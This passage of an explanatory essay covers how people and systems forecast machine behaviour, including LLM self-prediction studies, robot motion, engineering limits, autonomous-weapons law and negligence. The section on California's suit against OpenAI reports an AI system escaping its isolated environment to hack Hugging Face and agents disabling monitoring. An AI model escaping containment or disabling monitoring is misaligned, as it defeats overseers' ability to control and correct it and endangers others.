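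The method worked less well on the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts get worse on unfamiliar material mainly because their collection of questions covers too few possible combinations of demands. The collection also has too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail, and few tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so forecasting them will take harder questions and longer scales. The researchers propose a further set of ratings for questions at level 5 and above.

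### Asking the machine itself

A machine might have information about its own behaviour that no outside record contains, which researchers call privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested for it by training two language models on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model learned from 30,000 examples to answer questions about itself, such as what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be. The other model learned to answer the same questions about the first. If the records were all that mattered, neither should be consistently better at predicting the first model.

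On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than another model did. Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer.

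Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 replies from another model, without giving it information about how its own replies had changed. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-forecasts that adjust in this way could be valuable to a forecaster, because developers update their models often and an assessor trained on old records cannot adjust until somebody collects new ones.

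The researchers suspect that the model works out its reply internally and then reports the feature it was asked about. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and answer "u". In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of the work, a sceptic objects that the model may just be answering a rephrased question, "What is the second letter of the answer?", without examining itself. The objection casts doubt on whether the model is introspecting, but the forecast is equally useful either way.

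Anyone who can run the model on the prompt will see the reply, so they have little use for the model's self-forecasts, which were wrong about half the time. Self-forecasts would be most useful where running the model is slow, expensive or dangerous, but the models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

### Is the advantage real?

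*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation of such results. A model that predicts its own behaviour better than another model does may have no special insight into itself, because the other model may simply behave differently. A nearly identical model would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers therefore compared 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. For each pair of sentences that differed by a word or so, they calculated which one a model was more likely to produce, then asked the model which was better English. If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near twin's. They matched no better, and how well a model's answers matched another model's probabilities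 depended on how similar the two models were.

Both results can be correct, because Binder and colleagues found that models needed training to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues did not train theirs to do so. Song and colleagues' explanation also suggests that, in practice, a closely related model may forecast a machine almost as well as the machine can forecast itself.

Later studies have also gone both ways:

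- Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Training helped a great deal, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of whether models can judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, models did no better at this for themselves than for other models.
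- The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations held even when a stronger model wrote the alternatives.
- *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models learned to make choices according to random weights and could then report those weights. Ordinary models could not guess them. The trained models may, however, have stored the weights as facts about themselves instead of observing how they decide.

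*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models predict themselves better than other models do, because the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts, but that this does not show any awareness of how they work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more cautious, finding that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. This view fits the evidence better. The advantage is clearest with large models, short replies and special training, whereas Karvonen and colleagues tested small models. Nobody has established whether size explains the difference in results.

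### Motion that reveals a goal

A robot's planning software usually contains the robot's current goal, which bystanders don't know. The robot can reveal this goal through its movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), the roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

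In their model, observers expect a robot to act efficiently. Someone who knows the goal therefore expects the path that takes the least effort. Someone who sees only the start of a path judges each possible goal by how wasteful the path would be if that were the goal:

extra effort = effort so far + least effort from here to the goal − least effort from start to goal

chance of the goal ∝ chance before the motion began × *e*<sup>−extra effort</sup>

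The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to 1. A path's legibility is the average probability the observer assigns to the true goal during the motion, with early moments counting for more.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups. Both are 40 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The observer thinks them equally likely, and each 5 cm of travel counts as one unit of effort. The arm is going for the right-hand cup and has moved 20 cm forward:

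| Path | Position | Total distance if it ends at the right cup | Total distance if it ends at the left cup | Observer's chance for the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5 cm right of centre | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm | 71% |
| Swinging out | 15 cm right of centre | 45.6 cm | 57.0 cm | 91% |

The straight path to either cup is 41.2 cm long. Swinging out adds 4.4 cm but makes the arm's goal much clearer. Someone who already knew the goal would consider the wider path less than half as likely as the straight one. The robot's designer therefore has to decide which forecast people need to make. A worker who has just asked for the right-hand cup needs to know where the arm will pass, so the straight path is better. The wider path is better if the worker is about to reach for one of the cups and needs to know which one the robot will take.

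Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. But the model has limits, because a very wide swing may make people think the arm is heading for something else on the table.

### Comparing observers fairly

The studies in this section gave their forecasters different amounts of evidence. Vafa and colleagues' participants saw one answer before revising an estimate, and Schuff and colleagues' participants saw 20 examples. The random forests learned from about 14,500 questions, and Binder and colleagues' models from 30,000. A person might forecast a model well after studying thousands of its answers, while an assessor trained on only 20 would probably do badly. The forecasters also answered different questions, so their scores do not show which kind of observer is best in general.

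An assessor with a long record is the best-supported way to predict whether a language model will answer correctly. Its probabilities are close to the real success rates, whereas users' confidence is a poor guide. The best way to predict the exact wording of a short reply is to run a copy of the model under the same conditions. If that is impossible, a large model trained to predict itself has so far done better than an unrelated model trained on the same records. People may predict a nearby robot's next action well, especially if its designers have made its motion easy to interpret.

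Hong and Roth came closest to a direct comparison by asking people and language models to predict GPT-4's answers, but they did not include an assessor trained on GPT-4's record. None of these studies gave users, an assessor and the model itself the same questions and evidence, even for long tasks, in which an AI agent takes hundreds of steps and a user most needs to know in advance where it will go wrong.

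## How do engineers and rule-makers handle machines they cannot fully forecast?

People use machines long before anyone can forecast everything the machines will do. Engineers usually reduce what they need to forecast rather than wait for a better forecast. They can limit the machine itself, limit the surroundings in which it runs, or keep it away from cases whose outcome they cannot foresee, though each approach has drawbacks.

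### Limiting the machine

A lift in a large office block may run software that groups passengers by destination, so people in the lobby cannot tell which floor it will visit next. They can still be confident that it won't plunge to the basement, because a mechanical governor clamps the car to its guide rails if it moves much faster than its normal top speed. The governor works the same way whatever the software does, so an inspector who cannot follow the software can still forecast the car's highest speed. But a governor occasionally trips when nothing is wrong and leaves people stuck between floors.

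Engineers can also prove that a program has a property, such as that its loops will always end. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system always follows its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years, though later projects could reuse some of that work. It also assumed that the processor and the software that translates the code for it work correctly.

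A proof can cover only a property that someone can state exactly, such as "no program can write to memory it has no right to use." To prove that a car never drives dangerously, engineers would first have to define dangerous driving.

### Limiting the surroundings

Carmakers state the range of conditions in which each automated driving system is meant to work, called its operating domain. In December 2021, German regulators approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that could take over in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h. Its engineers did not have to forecast how it would deal with junctions or oncoming cars, but its owners could not use it in town or on an empty motorway. The engineers also had to forecast what would happen at the edge of the domain, because the car had to detect when traffic cleared and give the driver ten seconds to take over.

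Factories often put industrial robots behind fences, with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. This means nobody needs to know how the robot would react to a person, but the fence takes up floor space and prevents people from working alongside the robot.

Limiting how long a machine runs helps when its errors build up over time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the computers in American Patriot missile batteries counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a slightly smaller number, so their timing drifted by 0.0034 seconds for every hour they ran. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office, the designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place. One at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi missile approached. The radar searched nearly 700 metres from the missile's actual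 position, and the missile killed 28 soldiers. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have removed the error. Officials had warned crews about "very long" running times but had not said how long that was.

### Limiting the use

An owner can also let a machine handle only the cases in which it will probably succeed, which is how Zhou and colleagues' validity envelope works. Where to draw the line depends on what a mistake costs. If a machine has a chance *p* of handling a case correctly, the owner should let it do so when

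(1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake < cost of handling the case another way

Suppose a bank has a machine that reads handwritten cheques. A misreading costs £50, and a clerk who never makes mistakes costs 50p a cheque. The machine should read a cheque only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right. On a typical day, the machine has a 99.9% chance of being right on 9,000 cheques and a 90% chance on another 1,000.

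| Policy | Expected misreadings a day | Expected cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| The machine reads every cheque | 109 | £5,450 |
| Clerks read every cheque | 0 | £5,000 |
| Clerks read the 1,000 doubtful cheques | 9 | £950 |

The machine is worse than the clerks if it reads every cheque, but very useful if the bank knows which cheques to send to the clerks instead. This depends on the stated chances being right. If a new cheque design cuts the machine's accuracy on the 9,000 "easy" cheques to 98% and nobody notices, the last policy costs £9,500 a day. Refused cases can also arrive all at once, like the requests from Waymo's cars during the power cut, so the bank would need enough clerks for its worst day.

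### What "predictable" means for a weapon

Armed forces use all of these limits, and the debate about autonomous weapons has made people unusually careful about what they mean by predictability. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after someone switches it on.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if people can tell what it will do, and understandable if they can make sense of why it does it. Understandability depends on the person as well as the system. For example, a tired operator with ten seconds to decide may be unable to follow a program that its developer finds simple.

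Holland Michel divides predictability into two kinds. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate what it will do in a particular deployment. For example, a drone that maps the inside of buildings may have produced an accurate map in every test, but its operators still cannot say which way it will turn in a building they have never seen.

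Operational predictability depends partly on technical predictability. Other factors in the study include how complex and changeable the setting is, how far it differs from the test conditions, how long and how widely the system operates, and which other systems it interacts with. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a digest of the institute's research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) draw on the study to add the user's capacity to understand the system. They conclude that predictability and understandability are not fixed and cannot be measured the same way everywhere.

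The two kinds of predictability can differ greatly in the same machine. A landmine has high technical predictability because it reliably explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But the people who lay it cannot know whether a soldier will step on it next week or a farmer in twenty years.

Commanders most need a weapon to be predictable before a strike, when they decide whether to use it. Afterwards, investigators need it to be understandable so they can work out why it behaved as it did and whether the people responsible could reasonably have anticipated this. A 2020 summary, *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, lists the UNIDIR report's five recommendations, one of which is to develop standard measures for grading both qualities.

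### The case for a ban

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It argues that because users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the exact target, time or place of a strike, they must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. They can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small. If the weapon is so opaque that its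 users cannot predict its output at all, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing".

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It would also allow their use only where no civilians are present and where a human supervises the weapon and can switch it off. Targets would have to be military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A warship will almost certainly still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes, but a soldier who is wounded may stop being a lawful target within seconds.

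Militaries already observe many of these limits, for example when they use supervised guns to shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The area a weapon searches and the time it spends searching strongly affect the chance that it meets a civilian vehicle it would mistake for a target. Suppose that such vehicles enter each square kilometre at random, once every 50 hours on average. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour has about a 1% chance of meeting at least one. If it searches 20 square kilometres for ten hours, the chance is about 98%.

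### Are soldiers any more predictable?

Opponents of a ban can reply that shells miss, missiles malfunction and frightened soldiers do things their officers never expected. If the law tolerates all this, they argue, it should not require more of a machine.

The law cannot require perfect prediction, and the ICRC's proposal requires only "sufficient" prediction. A gunner firing ordinary shells cannot say where the next one will land, but can look up in a table how widely a hundred will scatter, because armies have fired many thousands in similar conditions. Nobody has such a table for a weapon that reacts to whatever its sensors pick up in an unfamiliar city. Holland Michel said in a UNIDIR announcement that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous ones fail in ways that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

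The comparison with soldiers has two other weaknesses. Copies of a program share the same faults, so a thousand of them can all make the same mistake at once, while soldiers differ enough that they seldom do. A court can also punish a soldier but not a program.

The ICRC's argument that weapon swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature is less convincing. The ICRC reasons that people can forecast a complex swarm only through probabilities tied to the inputs they anticipate, but gunners also rely on probabilities. A better objection is that nobody has measured a swarm's probabilities in real battle conditions, though this objection would weaken if someone did.

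Writers on autonomous weapons agree that much depends on the setting. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war may depend largely on the environment, the targets and how long they act alone. The hardest legal question is still open. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a military-law centre at West Point, opens its list of ten questions with whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

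### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, were able to block the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

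The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an agreement, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Until states agree on something more specific, the general ban on indiscriminate weapons is the main rule against unpredictable ones.

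### What a careful person would have foreseen

After a harm occurs, courts have to decide whether someone should have forecast it. In negligence cases they ask what a reasonably careful person in the defendant's position could have foreseen. Defendants may be liable for a danger they never thought about. If they took proper care, they are not liable merely because the danger looks obvious in hindsight.

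The ruling depends largely on what the court thinks this imaginary observer would have known. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and two days later sparks from welding at a wharf set the oil alight. The wharf's owners sued, but in 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled against them because the ship's crew could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owner of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued and presented different evidence. In 1966 the Privy Council ruled that a competent chief engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire and should have stopped the spill, which was easy to do.

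The law can hold people liable for an accident even if they couldn't have forecast exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when one fell in and exploded. Britain's highest court held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that this was enough for liability even if nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

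A European directive of 1985 makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. Most countries excuse them if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the law compares the manufacturer with a much better-informed observer.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning blame. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they assume one of them could control it and foresee what it would do. A machine that keeps learning in use may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody can then be fairly blamed, so society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

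Critics reply that people still make the decisions that matter. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that people set these machines' goals, supervise them and can redesign or stop them. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that the ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover these cases. A person can also be blamed for choosing to release a machine they know is unpredictable, much as a tiger's owner is responsible for an attack even if they couldn't foresee when it would happen or who would be hurt.

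Spazian and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a paradox of "known unknowns". It may be impossible to hold someone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet all autonomous systems fail, which is a reason to anticipate some kind of harm. The ruling in *Hughes* suggests that courts can deal with many such cases, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Rules that make the owner pay regardless of fault can compensate victims in the rest. The remaining gap concerns blame when a careful developer's machine causes a new kind of harm. Even when someone is to blame, it can be hard to say who, because several people or organisations may share the job of preventing an unintended effect.

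### California's suit against OpenAI

A San Francisco court may soon have to consider what a developer should have foreseen. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing got out of its isolated environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

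Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He claims this puts the public at risk and makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

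OpenAI replied that Bonta seems to have singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. If every laboratory had the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But if they had all identified it before July, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an incident.

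Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that some of its agents had disabled monitoring, and a later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both came too late to show what a careful developer would have known in July, but they are relevant to whether a judge should order changes now. The court has not yet decided whether the attack was foreseeable.

### When people want a machine to be unpredictable

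Sometimes a forecastable machine is the problem. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to randomise the times and places of their checkpoints, so that an attacker who watched for weeks would not find a pattern to exploit. Choosing every option equally often is not always best, however. Suppose guards can cover only one of two terminals, and an attacker gains 3 points by reaching the main one unguarded, 1 point by reaching the small one unguarded, and nothing if the guards are there. The attacker knows the guards' probabilities and picks the better target:

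| How often the guards choose the main terminal | Attacker's best target | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Small terminal | 1 |
| Half the time | Main terminal | 1.5 |
| Three quarters of the time | Either | 0.75 |

An even split makes the guards hardest to forecast, but it gives the attacker twice as much as the best split does.

In a war, a drone needs to be predictable to its own side but unpredictable to the enemy. If it always turns left under fire, friendly pilots can fly safely beside it, but enemy gunners will soon learn where to aim. One compromise is to let it turn at random within a corridor that only its own side knows.

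People also want surprises from machines that do original work. In March 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some commentators at first took for a mistake. The program had estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game. If its designers could have predicted every move from their own skill at Go, they could have played as well as it did and would have had little reason to build it.
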